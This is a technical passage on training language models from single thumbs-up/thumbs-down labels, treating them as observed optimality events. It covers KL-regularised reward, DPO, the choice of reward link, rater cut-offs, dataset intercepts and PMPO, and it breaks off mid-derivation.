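# Treating thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as observed optimality events

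## Approval labels and the optimality variable

An approval label is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down that a person gives to one answer from a language model. Developers can train a model on these labels, but most preference training uses paired comparisons, in which a rater picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. Approval labels don't require a second answer or a shared prompt. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) gives this as their advantage and names KTO and BCO, two loss functions for single labels, as the representative methods.

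Control as inference, an older idea from reinforcement learning (the study of how programs learn to act from numerical rewards), offers a way to understand what these methods aim at. It adds a yes/no random variable O, the optimality variable, to a decision problem to indicate whether an action counts as good. Choosing well then means working out which actions are probable given that O = 1. A thumbs-up looks like an observation of O = 1, and a thumbs-down like an observation of O = 0. This reading is natural and gives training a definite target, but it needs assumptions that researchers using control as inference never had to defend, because they never observed O.

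### Reward and the reference model

A language model takes a prompt $x$ and produces an answer $y$ one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The probability of the whole answer, $\pi(y \mid x)$, is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. Here, we treat a language model as a probability distribution over all possible answers for each prompt. Training moves probability from some answers to others.

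Preference training usually starts from a model that developers have already tuned on good example answers. A frozen copy of that starting point serves as the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A reward function $r(x, y)$ scores each answer. Maximising the score alone works badly, because, as Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out, it collapses the model into a degenerate distribution. A learned reward is also accurate only near the kind of answers that went into fitting it. The standard objective therefore charges the model for drifting away from the reference:

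$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The KL divergence is the average, over answers drawn from $\pi$, of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. It equals zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they separate. The number $\beta$ sets the price of drift. This problem has an exact solution:

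$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

This follows from rewriting the objective in terms of $\pi^*$, which gives $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. Only the second term depends on $\pi$, and it is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) works through an example with two possible outputs. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, their rewards are 1 and −0.5, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The exponential factors, $\exp(r/\beta)$, are 7.39 and 0.37. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 4.43 and 0.15, and dividing by the sum gives final probabilities of 0.97 and 0.03. Korbak and Perez read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior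 and the reward as the evidence that updates it.

The reward itself usually comes from paired comparisons, by way of the Bradley–Terry model. Write $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ for the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The model then states that

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big).$$

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. Solving the closed form for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log(\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The logarithm in the first term is the log-ratio, which measures how far training has raised or lowered an answer. Put this expression into Bradley–Terry, and $Z(x)$ cancels because both answers share a prompt. What remains is the DPO loss. Write $h_\theta(x,y)$ for the log-ratio of the model in training,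 $\pi_\theta$. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big)\Big], \qquad h_\theta = \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

### Planning by supposing success

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, gives the account of the optimality variable that most later work cites. An agent passes through states $s_t$, takes actions $a_t$ and collects a reward at each step. Levine attaches to every step a binary variable $O_t$, where $O_t = 1$ means that the step is optimal, and stipulates

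$$P(O_t = 1 \mid s_t, a_t) = \exp\big(r(s_t, a_t)\big).$$

A probability cannot exceed one, so the reward must be at most zero. This restriction is mild because, if rewards have an upper bound, subtracting the maximum from all of them satisfies it without changing which behaviour is best.

Planning then means assuming that $O_t = 1$ at every step and inferring which actions are probable. The probability of a trajectory is proportional to its probability under the world's dynamics times the exponential of its total reward. In a deterministic world, the trajectory with the highest total reward is the most probable, and probability falls exponentially as total reward decreases. Levine grants that the exponential might at first seem "a peculiar and arbitrary choice". Rawat calls it a modelling assumption, which researchers make because the resulting posterior matches a known form of reinforcement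 learning that adds a bonus for randomness in the policy.

In a random environment, an agent that assumes it will succeed also assumes it will be lucky. Levine shows that such an agent will accept extreme risks for some chance of a high reward, and he corrects this by holding the dynamics fixed during inference. A language model that answers a single prompt does not have this problem, because nothing outside the model affects the answer while the model writes it.

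The single-answer case is in fact the simplest one the framework allows. The prompt is the state, the whole answer is the action, and there is one step. Levine assumes for convenience that all actions are equally likely beforehand; here the reference model supplies the prior instead. Bayes' rule gives

$$p(y \mid x, O=1) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,P(O=1 \mid x, y)}{P(O=1 \mid x)}.$$

This conditioned policy is the distribution of the reference model's answers, given that they count as good. Setting $P(O=1 \mid x,y) = \exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ turns it into the closed-form solution above, with $Z(x)$ as the denominator, so penalised reward maximisation and conditioning on success produce the same policy.

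### From a device to an observation

In Levine's framework, someone first specifies the reward, the exponential converts it into a probability, and the calculation always sets O to 1. Levine remarks that the weight given to $O = 0$ "doesn't matter", and that one could delete O and keep $\exp(r)$ as a bare weight. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026), a comparison of planning methods, also starts from a reward and subtracts a constant from it to keep the likelihood at or below one.

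With thumbs feedback, the rater instead supplies $O$, which is sometimes 0, and the reward has to be inferred. Adding a constant to every reward is then no longer harmless. Subtracting $\log 2$ from every reward halves $P(O=1 \mid x,y)$ for every answer but leaves the conditioned policy unchanged, because the factor of one half cancels. But if these are probabilities of real thumbs-up, the shifted rewards predict half as many of them, and anyone with the data can see which version is wrong. The probability of $O=0$, which Levine could ignore, now determines how much a thumbs-down affects the inferred reward.

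Fu, Singh and colleagues partly anticipated this idea for robot control in *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018). They interpreted the optimality variable O as indicating whether some event, which they called an "optimality event", has happened, and the reward as the log-probability of that event. A user can then specify a task by giving examples in which the event has happened, such as images of a desired goal, so all the user's examples have O = 1. Their method learns the event's probability by training a classifier to separate these examples from whatever the current policy produces. They objected that the more obvious approach, a plain classifier of desired against undesired states, leaves it unclear how to sample the negatives. Thumbs-down labels remove some of that difficulty because a person has judged each negative.

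*Optimistic Reinforcement Learning by Forward Kullback-Leibler Divergence Optimization* (2021) is another precedent, and it also uses O = 0, defining a non-optimal policy from $1 - P(O=1)$ alongside the optimal one. Its O is still computed from a value function, so no label could contradict it. The paper also notes that any monotonic function with values between 0 and 1 could connect value to optimality, and that the exponential is one example. The choice of function is mostly a matter of convenience when O is only a modeling device, but once raters supply O, each choice assigns a different reward to the same labels.

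### Log-probability or log-odds

Let $p = P(O=1 \mid x,y)$ be the approval probability of an answer. Two functions linking $p$ to the reward $r$ matter for approval labels. Levine's exponential link sets $p = \exp(r)$, so the reward is $\log p$ and cannot exceed zero. The logistic link sets $p = \sigma(r)$, so the reward is the log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, and can take any real value.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, introduce a binary variable for whether an answer is "good" and set the goal of training as sampling from the reference policy conditioned on the answer being good. Comparing Bayes' rule with the closed-form solution for KL-regularised reward maximisation shows that, at $\beta = 1$, the reward must be $\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the answer is good. A reward model trained on single good/bad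 labels with the usual cross-entropy loss estimates the log-odds instead, so one has to convert its output $r$ to $\log \sigma(r)$ to reach the conditioned policy. Using the log-odds directly gives the odds-tilted policy, which reweights the reference by $p/(1-p)$ instead of by $p$.

The gap between the two rewards is $-\log(1-p)$, which is approximately $p$ when $p$ is small and grows without bound as $p$ approaches one.

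| Approval probability | Log-probability | Log-odds | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.61 | −4.60 | 0.01 |
| 0.10 | −2.30 | −2.20 | 0.11 |
| 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| 0.90 | −0.11 | 2.20 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | −0.01 | 4.60 | 4.61 |
| 0.999 | −0.001 | 6.91 | 6.91 |

Suppose the reference model splits its probability evenly between two answers. If raters approve them 9% and 6% of the time, the conditioned policy gives the better answer a probability of 60%, and the odds-tilted policy gives it 61%. If raters approve them 90% and 60% of the time, the conditioned policy still gives the better answer 60%, because the ratio of approval rates is the same, but the odds-tilted policy gives it 86%. Wang and colleagues consider a more extreme case, where the approval probabilities are 0.99 and 0.999. Using log-odds as the reward raises the better answer relative to the other by a factor of about 10,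 while using log-probability raises it by a factor of about 1.01. They doubt that a learned reward model can reliably tell such answers apart. If it can't, the factor of 10 mostly amplifies noise.

The links also differ when an answer must satisfy several criteria. Wang and colleagues compare an answer that has a 0.9 chance of being judged good on each of two properties with one that scores 0.45 and 0.99. Their summed log-odds are equal, because the second answer's high score makes up for its low one. Summing log-probabilities favours the balanced answer, whose product of probabilities is about 1.8 times as large. That product is the chance of being judged good on both properties if the two judgments are independent.

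They fitted reward models to human comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness, then trained a small PaLM 2 model against either the raw reward or its log-probability form. The log-probability form gave more improvement for the same drift from the starting model. This is decent evidence for flattening the reward at high values. It applies less directly to thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, because the reward models were fitted to pairwise comparisons and other models judged the outputs.

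Neither link requires $\beta = 1$. In general, maximising $\log p$ under the penalty reweights the reference by $p^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 1/2$ the weight is $p^2$, the chance that two independent raters would both approve, so lowering $\beta$ below one amounts to conditioning on more than one thumbs-up.

When approval is all or nothing, as when a program checks whether an answer is valid, $p$ is 0 or 1, the log-odds are infinite, and the conditioned policy is the reference model with the invalid answers filtered out. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, among all distributions that produce only valid answers, this one is closest to the reference in KL divergence. Training with the 0/1 mark as the reward reaches it only in the limit as $\beta$ goes to 0, because the closed form raises valid answers over invalid ones by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, which is finite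 for any positive $\beta$. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) uses the same filtered distribution as the training target and notes that an ideal update leaves it unchanged. With human approval, repeated updates keep changing the policy. If the trained model becomes the new reference and is conditioned on another thumbs-up, the weight on each answer goes from $p$ to $p^2$, and each further round makes answers with middling approval less likely relative to those with higher approval.

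### Approval rate, cut-off and intercept

Three quantities come up in every method that learns from single labels, and it is easy to take one for another.

The approval rate is the share of the reference model's answers that raters approve. At one prompt it is $P(O=1 \mid x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,P(O=1 \mid x,y)$, which is the denominator of the conditioned policy. Averaging this over prompts gives the overall rate. In the example with approval probabilities of 90% and 60%, the approval rate is 75%. It depends on both the rater and the reference model, so a better reference model has a higher approval rate under the same rater.

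The cut-off is the quality level above which a rater gives a thumbs-up. If an answer has quality $r(x,y)$, the rater's cut-off is $c$, and the judgment has logistic random error, then $P(O=1 \mid x,y) = \sigma(r(x,y) - c)$. Wang and colleagues set such a cut-off by hand. For harmlessness they used the reward of a stock refusal. For helpfulness they drew 64 answers per prompt from the starting model and used the 85th percentile of their rewards, so an error-free rater would approve 15% of answers.

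Under the logistic model, the cut-off $c$ affects the conditioned policy but not the odds-tilted policy. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference model and differ in quality by one unit. The odds-tilted policy gives the better answer a probability of 73% whatever the cut-off, because changing $c$ multiplies all the odds by the same factor. The conditioned policy gives it 72.5% if the cut-off is four units above the weaker answer, but 50.3% if it is four units below. A lenient rater approves nearly everything, so conditioning on approval barely changes the reference model.

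The intercept is the part of a label's log-odds that does not depend on which answer the rater saw. Separating it out requires a convention, because a constant can always move from one part to the other. The convention that suits language models takes $\beta$ times the log-ratio as the part that varies with the answer. The closed-form solution then gives

$$\log\frac{P(O=1 \mid x,y)}{P(O=0 \mid x,y)} = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \underbrace{\beta \log Z(x) - c}_{\text{intercept}}.$$

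The intercept thus mixes how well the reference model does at the prompt with how demanding the rater is. It cancels when one rater compares two answers to the same prompt, but not when the rater labels a single answer. With $\beta = 1$, the intercept equals the logarithm of the average odds of approval under the reference model. The log-odds of the approval rate are a good substitute for it when approval is rare, but not when approval is common. For the answers with 90% and 60% approval, the intercept is $\log 5.25$, or 1.66, whereas the log-odds of the 75% approval rate are 1.10. At 9% and 6% approval, the two values differ by less than 0.01.

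### The exploration objection

O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) argue in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* that the "posterior" over optimality in control as inference bears no close relation to what an agent should believe about which action is best. In their simplest example, only one of many actions has an unknown reward. Action 1 always gives 1. Action 2 gives either +2 or −2, with equal probability, and its reward is the same on every trial. All the others give slightly less than 1. An agent with many rounds ahead should try action 2 at once, since a single trial reveals its reward. The inference framework ranks actions by expected reward alone, which for action 2 is zero, so it favours the other actions and may almost never learn what action 2 gives. The best strategy loses 1.5 units of reward on average compared with an agent that knew the answer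 from the start. The loss of soft Q-learning, a standard algorithm from the framework, grows at least in proportion to the number of actions.

In *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right*, Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue (2023) trace the failure to treating the optimality variables as observed and computing their probability from the reward. They call an action optimal in a state only if the best policy, which the agent does not yet know, would take it there. No one has observed whether it would, and $\exp(r)$ is not the probability that it would.

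Part of this criticism no longer applies when O is a thumbs-up. The event is then a rater's approval, which several answers to the same prompt can earn without being the best available. The probability of approval is a frequency that can be checked against data, so conditioning on approval is ordinary Bayesian inference. This differs from the algorithms in which, as O'Donoghue and colleagues acknowledge, the framework's probabilities act as "dummy variables".

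The point about uncertainty still applies. A method has to estimate $p$ from a limited number of labels, and if it uses only its best estimate, it ignores how certain that estimate is. An answer with one thumbs-up out of two and an answer with five hundred out of a thousand both get $p = 0.5$ and the same weight, although we would learn far more from one more label on the first. On a fixed log of past labels, this causes overconfidence about rarely judged answers. The harm is greater when the trained model goes back to users and its own answers determine which labels come in next, which is the situation O'Donoghue and colleagues describe. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) suggests that the harm is considerable. Its algorithm for learning from human feedback models the uncertainty in the reward and uses it to choose what to ask raters, and it needs far fewer human judgments for the same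 performance. Those judgments are choices between two answers, and the gain also depends on a small positive nudge to each training signal, so it is unclear how much of the gain would carry over to thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels.

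## What a comparison cancels and a single label leaves in

Under the logistic model, the log-odds of a thumbs-up are $\beta h^*(x,y)$ plus the intercept $\beta \log Z(x) - c$, where $h^*$ is the log-ratio of the policy that maximises the penalised reward. DPO uses the same link between reward and policy for comparisons, but *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) points out that the link does not depend on the Bradley–Terry model. It therefore works for single labels too.

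One more term comes from the way labels reach a dataset. Annoyed users may press a button more readily than contented ones, and developers may throw away part of a surplus of thumbs-up. Let $s_1$ be the probability that a thumbs-up enters the dataset, and $s_0$ the probability that a thumbs-down does. By Bayes' rule, this filter multiplies the odds of a thumbs-up by $s_1/s_0$. Among the labels that end up in the dataset,

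$$\log\frac{P(O=1 \mid x,y,\text{in data})}{P(O=0 \mid x,y,\text{in data})} = \beta h^*(x,y) + \underbrace{\beta \log Z(x) \;-\; c \;+\; \log\frac{s_1}{s_0}}_{\text{intercept}}.$$

The intercept now has a third part, which reflects how the dataset came about. A single label depends on the sum of the three parts, so we can't separate them from it. *Equity-Directed Bootstrapping* (2021), a paper on resampling data to make classifiers fairer, notes that in logistic regression a separate intercept for each group is equivalent to a separate threshold for each group. A lenient rater and a filter that favours thumbs-up are therefore indistinguishable in the data.

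Even the split between $\beta \log Z(x)$ and $c$ is partly a convention, because adding the same constant to every quality and to the cut-off changes no label. Their difference does have a definite value. If $\omega(x,y)$ stands for the odds of approval before any filtering, then

$$\beta \log Z(x) - c = \beta \log \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\omega(x,y)^{1/\beta}.$$

At $\beta = 1$ this is the logarithm of the average odds.

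### One prompt with three answers

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, and every label enters the dataset. With $\beta = 1$, the quantities are as follows.

| Answer | Reference probability | Approval probability | Odds of approval | Conditioned policy | Odds-tilted policy | Log-ratio of the odds-tilted policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 9 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
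| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.06 | −1.57 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.005 | −3.77 |

The approval rate is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.62. The average odds are 0.5 × 9 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.11 = 4.82, so the intercept is log 4.82, or 1.57. Adding 1.57 to each number in the last column recovers the log-odds of approval, which are 2.20, 0 and −2.20.

The two target policies set different thresholds for an answer to gain probability. Under the conditioned policy, raters must approve the answer more often than the approval rate of 62%. Under the odds-tilted policy, its odds of approval must exceed the average odds, which requires an approval probability above 83%. This second threshold rises as $\beta$ falls. At $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, the formula above gives an intercept of 2.13, just below A's log-odds of 2.20, and the threshold is 89%. With a weak penalty on drift,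 the best policy puts nearly all its probability on A, and even a good answer loses probability if a better one exists.

Now suppose users who dislike an answer are three times as likely to press a button as users who like it. The filter subtracts log 3, or 1.10, from the intercept. In the dataset, 75% of A's labels are thumbs-up, 25% of B's and about 4% of C's. All three answers look worse than they are, but A's odds are still nine times B's, and B's are nine times C's.

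Epidemiologists rely on the same fact. When a disease is rare, a random sample contains few patients, so researchers recruit patients and healthy people separately and compare the two groups. The proportion of patients in such a case–control study reflects the recruitment plan. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics textbook, proves that logistic regression still works here, following Prentice and Pyke (1979). Sampling by outcome adds $\log(s_1/s_0)$ to the intercept and leaves every other coefficient unchanged. One example in the book is a Canadian study of 1,021 people that looked for a link between immune-receptor genes and Crohn's disease. The coefficients on the genes have their usual meaning, but nobody can work out how common Crohn's disease is from the fitted intercept of −2.40.

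### Subtracting two labels

Take two answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, to the same prompt, and let the same rater label both. Subtracting one label's log-odds from the other's removes the whole intercept:

$$\log\frac{\omega(x,y_1)}{\omega(x,y_2)} = \beta\big(h^*(x,y_1) - h^*(x,y_2)\big).$$

The right-hand side has the same form as the quantity inside the DPO loss. But a difference between two log-odds is not yet a comparison, in which a rater picks one answer. To get from labels to a choice, suppose that the rater labels the two answers independently, and keep only the cases in which exactly one gets a thumbs-up. Write $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the approval probabilities. The first answer alone gets a thumbs-up with probability $p_1(1-p_2)$, and the second alone with probability $p_2(1-p_1)$. Given that exactly one does, the probability that it is the first is

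$$\frac{p_1(1-p_2)}{p_1(1-p_2) + p_2(1-p_1)} = \frac{\omega_1}{\omega_1+\omega_2} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big).$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model. The middle step divides the numerator and denominator by $(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$, and the last step uses $\omega = \exp(r - c)$, so $e^{-c}$ cancels. A filter on single labels also cancels, because a pair with one thumbs-up and one thumbs-down is kept with probability $s_1 s_0$ whichever answer got the thumbs-up.

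Of A and B, the rater approves only A 45% of the time (0.9 × 0.5) and only B 5% of the time (0.1 × 0.5), so A wins 90% of the cases where the rater approves exactly one of the two. A stricter rater, whose cut-off is higher by log 9, or 2.20, approves A 50% of the time, B 10% and C about 1%. This rater also approves only A 45% of the time (0.5 × 0.9) and only B 5% of the time (0.5 × 0.1), so A again wins 90% of those cases.

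*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) credits this argument to Andrich (1978), who started from the Rasch model of educational testing. In that model, a candidate of ability $\lambda_i$ passes a test of difficulty $\delta_v$ with probability $\sigma(\lambda_i - \delta_v)$. If two candidates sit the same test and exactly one passes, the probability that it was the first does not depend on the test's difficulty. Here answers correspond to candidates, and a rater's cut-off corresponds to a test's difficulty. Likewise, if two raters label the same answer and exactly one approves, the probability that it was the first rater does not depend on the answer's quality. In the example, the lenient rater is the one who approves in 90% of such cases, whether the answer is A, B or C. We can therefore learn from shared answers how far apart two cut-offs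 are, but not where either lies.

Hamilton and colleagues give a second reading of the Rasch model, in which one candidate's ability serves as the difficulty of the other's test. On this reading, a paired comparison is an approval label whose cut-off is the other answer's quality, so nobody has to estimate a separate cut-off.

The derivation discards pairs with equal labels, but a person asked to compare two answers has to pick one. They address this with a "sudden death" contest, in which two teams play rounds until one succeeds and the other fails. The first team's chance of winning is again $\omega_1/(\omega_1+\omega_2)$, where each team's strength $\omega_i$ is its odds of success. So a rater who kept re-judging both answers until the verdicts differed would also follow the Bradley–Terry model. Real raters may not do this. The derivation shows that labels and comparisons can come from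 the same underlying qualities, but not that they do in a given dataset.

### Matched pairs

The statistical method closest to learning from comparisons is conditional logistic regression, which Breslow, Day and colleagues devised in 1978 for matched case–control studies. Researchers match each patient with a healthy person of, say, the same age and neighbourhood. Each pair has its own intercept, which accounts for everything the two people share. Conditioning on exactly one of them being ill then eliminates the intercept by the algebra above. Matching on age and neighbourhood corresponds to having the same rater compare two responses to the same prompt.

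*Spatial modeling of randomly acquired characteristics on outsoles* (2019) applies the method to forensic shoeprints to estimate where scratches and other accidental marks tend to appear on a sole. Some shoes have far more marks than others, so the model gives each shoe its own intercept. To save computation, the researchers keep only a sample of the unmarked locations, which shifts every intercept. Neither the intercepts nor the shift appears in the conditional likelihood, so the location effects being estimated are the same with or without subsampling.

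Estimating a separate intercept for every pair, instead of conditioning, greatly overstates the difference between the answers when each pair has only two observations. For any assumed difference $d$ in log-odds, the best-fitting intercept in a decided pair places the two answers at $+d/2$ and $-d/2$. Because A wins 90% of the decided pairs, the fit needs $\sigma(d/2) = 0.9$, which makes $d$ equal to 4.39, twice the true value of 2.20. The estimated odds ratio is then 81 instead of 9. Collecting more pairs does not help, because each pair adds another intercept to estimate. Any method that tries to learn a separate intercept for each prompt from a handful of labels risks the same error.

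### When the terms do not cancel

The formula for the chance that the first answer wins, $\omega_1/(\omega_1+\omega_2)$, holds whenever the labels are independent, but the cut-off drops out of it only if the rater's errors are logistic. Suppose the errors are normal with a standard deviation of one, and two answers differ in quality by one unit. If the cut-off lies midway between them, the better answer wins 83% of the decided pairs. If the cut-off lies two units above the better answer, it wins 95%. Under normal errors, a strict rater therefore appears to discriminate more sharply than a moderate one, even though the answers are the same.

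The choice between a logistic and a normal curve matters mostly at the extremes. *Linear Model and Extensions* calculates that the two curves, once rescaled to match, never differ by more than about 0.009 in probability. That gap is negligible for an answer that raters approve half the time, but not when they approve one answer in a thousand, because a small difference in probability can then change the odds by a large factor. The textbook also cites a proof by Kagan (2001) that the logistic curve is the only one for which sampling by outcome changes only the intercept. With other curves, filtering the labels by outcome can change the other coefficients too.

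The labels also have to come from the same rater. If the strict rater labels A and the lenient one labels B, both answers get a thumbs-up half the time and look equally good, because the difference between the two cut-offs remains after the subtraction. A single rater's cut-off can drift from day to day without harm, as long as it is the same for both answers in a pair, since A wins 90% of the decided cases at any cut-off. Differences in precision do not cancel. If one rater judges with twice as much random error as another, the cut-off still cancels, but the difference in quality counts for only half as much.

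The prompt must also be the same. If the prompts differ, the difference in $\beta \log Z(x)$ remains, and it can be large, because a mediocre answer to an easy question may get more thumbs-up than the best available answer to a hard one. Pairing a thumbs-up from one prompt with a thumbs-down from another therefore mixes the quality of the answers with the difficulty of the questions. The filter cancels only if $s_1/s_0$ is the same for every answer. If people who dislike long answers complain while people who like them stay silent, length lowers the log-odds in the dataset by more than it lowers approval, and subtraction does not remove the excess.

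People may also not choose in line with a single quality score. For example, someone may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) cautions that the data may not have the structure Bradley–Terry assumes, in which case it is unclear whether the fitted model recovers the true preferences.

### What comparisons cannot reveal

The lenient and the strict rater produce the same comparisons between A and B, but their labels are very different. The lenient rater approves both answers 45% of the time and neither 5% of the time, while the strict rater approves both 5% of the time and neither 45% of the time. Someone who sees only comparisons cannot tell whether the model has two good answers or two bad ones. Allowing ties would not reveal this either, since a tie indicates only that the answers are about equally good.

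Losing the cut-off doesn't affect the optimal policy when the reward is the log-odds. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, and they show that equivalent rewards produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy. A cut-off shifts the log-odds in this way, so comparisons among A, B and C completely determine the odds-tilted policy, which is the same for both raters.

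Comparisons do not determine the conditioned policy, whose reward is the log-probability of approval. Raising the cut-off by 2.20 lowers that reward by 0.59 for A, 1.61 for B and 2.10 for C, so the shift is no longer uniform. Conditioning on the strict rater's approval gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.89, 0.11 and 0.01, against 0.73, 0.24 and 0.03 for the lenient rater. Anyone who wants the model to answer as the reference model does when people approve must know how often people approve, and comparisons do not contain that information. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) prove the related result that prompt-specific shifts leave Bradley–Terry preferences unchanged but, with a fixed reference point, alter the values of single answers.

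Single labels contain the information that a comparison cancels only if filtering has not removed it. When developers balance a dataset to have equal numbers of thumbs-up and thumbs-down, the proportion of thumbs-up no longer reflects the approval rate. *Statistical inference for case-control logistic regression via integrating external summary data* (2024) offers a way to recover that rate from a known average in the whole population. This average is a weighted mix of the averages among cases (here, thumbs-up) and controls (thumbs-down), and the weight on cases is the approval rate.

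Such an average is easy to get with a language model, because one can draw as many answers from the reference model as needed. In the example, A makes up 50% of the reference model's answers, 72.6% of those that raters approve and 13.2% of those they reject. The approval rate must therefore be (50 − 13.2)/(72.6 − 13.2), or 62%. This works even on a balanced dataset, but only if the labelled answers originally came from the reference model and were filtered by label alone. Logs from an older version of a product would fail the first requirement.

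### What a wrong intercept does

Suppose raters have labelled A and B many times but have never seen C. A developer fixes the intercept at some value $b$, sets $\beta = 1$, and fits the labels by logistic regression with the log-ratio as the varying term. For the predictions to match the labels, the trained model must give A a probability of $0.5 \times 9 \times e^{-b}$ and B a probability of $0.3 \times 1 \times e^{-b}$. Since the probabilities must sum to one, C gets the rest.

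| Intercept used in training | A | B | C (never labelled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 (too high) | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| 1.57 (correct) | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.005 |
| 0.49 (log-odds of the approval rate) | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 0 (no intercept) | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0 |

With the correct intercept, C ends up with the right probability even though nobody labelled it. With an intercept of 2.00, the model assigns too little probability to A and B, and C rises from 0.20 to 0.35. Raters would reject C nine times out of ten, but the dataset has no label for C that would lower its probability. With an intercept above 2.20, training would push even A, the best answer, below its reference probability.

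When the intercept is too low, the probabilities that would match the labels instead add up to more than one, so no model can fit them exactly. The best fit gives C zero probability and still gets the ratio of A to B wrong. The last two rows assume five labels on A for every three on B. A should be 15 times as likely as B, but with no intercept it is only about four times as likely. In the third row, using the log-odds of the approval rate as the intercept gives B more than twice the probability it should have.

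A real language model has an enormous number of possible answers to most prompts, and raters see very few of them, so the unlabelled answers can gain or lose plenty of probability. An intercept that is too high by $e$ multiplies the target probability of every labelled answer by $\exp(-e/\beta)$, so a small $\beta$ magnifies the error. At $\beta = 0.1$, an intercept that is too high by 0.5 makes each target about 150 times too small. Training usually stops long before a model reaches such targets, and a change to one answer spreads to similar ones, so the actual damage is smaller and harder to predict, but training still pushes the model in the wrong direction.

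Experiments suggest that the level matters. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, trained a plain classifier of this kind with and without a common shift in the reward. The shift improved results on both paired datasets and with both base models. Ethayarajh and colleagues removed the reference point, which plays a similar part, from their loss, and scores on two reasoning benchmarks fell by about four points. Both experiments compare some shift with none, so they are evidence against ignoring the intercept, but they don't support any particular estimate of it.

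Fitting the intercept along with the model does not solve the problem by itself. Labels on A and B supply two log-odds, but the probability of A, the probability of B and $b$ are all unknown, so the first two rows of the table match the labels equally well. Comparisons also leave the overall level of the two probabilities undetermined. Any policy that makes A 15 times as likely as B minimises the DPO loss for that pair, including one that gives A 0.15, B 0.01 and C 0.84. Cancelling the intercept prevents a wrong intercept from pushing the probabilities to the wrong level, but only single labels with a correct intercept determine the right level.

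That advantage requires a way to determine the intercept, and thumbs data often contain just one label per prompt. If each prompt had its own free intercept, the intercepts alone could explain every label, high for a thumbs-up and low for a thumbs-down, and the model would learn nothing about the answers from the labels. To learn from such data, a method has to assume something about how the intercept varies across prompts.

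## PMPO: conditioning the model on approval

When the reference model generates the answers, those that raters approve are already a sample from the conditioned policy, so a method that only imitates them doesn't need the intercept. PMPO starts from approved answers and then adds disapproved ones, for which the approval rate matters again. In the Google DeepMind paper *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024) define a binary variable S, equivalent to the optimality variable O, that equals 1 when an answer is preferred. They train the model to make S = 1 as probable as possible. PMPO is short for "preference based MPO", after MPO, an earlier reinforcement-learning algorithm from some of the same researchers.

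### Expectation–maximisation

At a single prompt, PMPO maximises the logarithm of the trained model's own approval rate:

$$\log P_\theta(O=1 \mid x) = \log \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,P(O=1 \mid x,y).$$

The sum runs over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it for a real language model. Expectation–maximisation, a general statistical method that Dempster, Laird and Rubin described in 1977 and Dayan and Hinton applied to reinforcement learning in 1997, works with a lower bound instead. For any distribution $q$ over answers,

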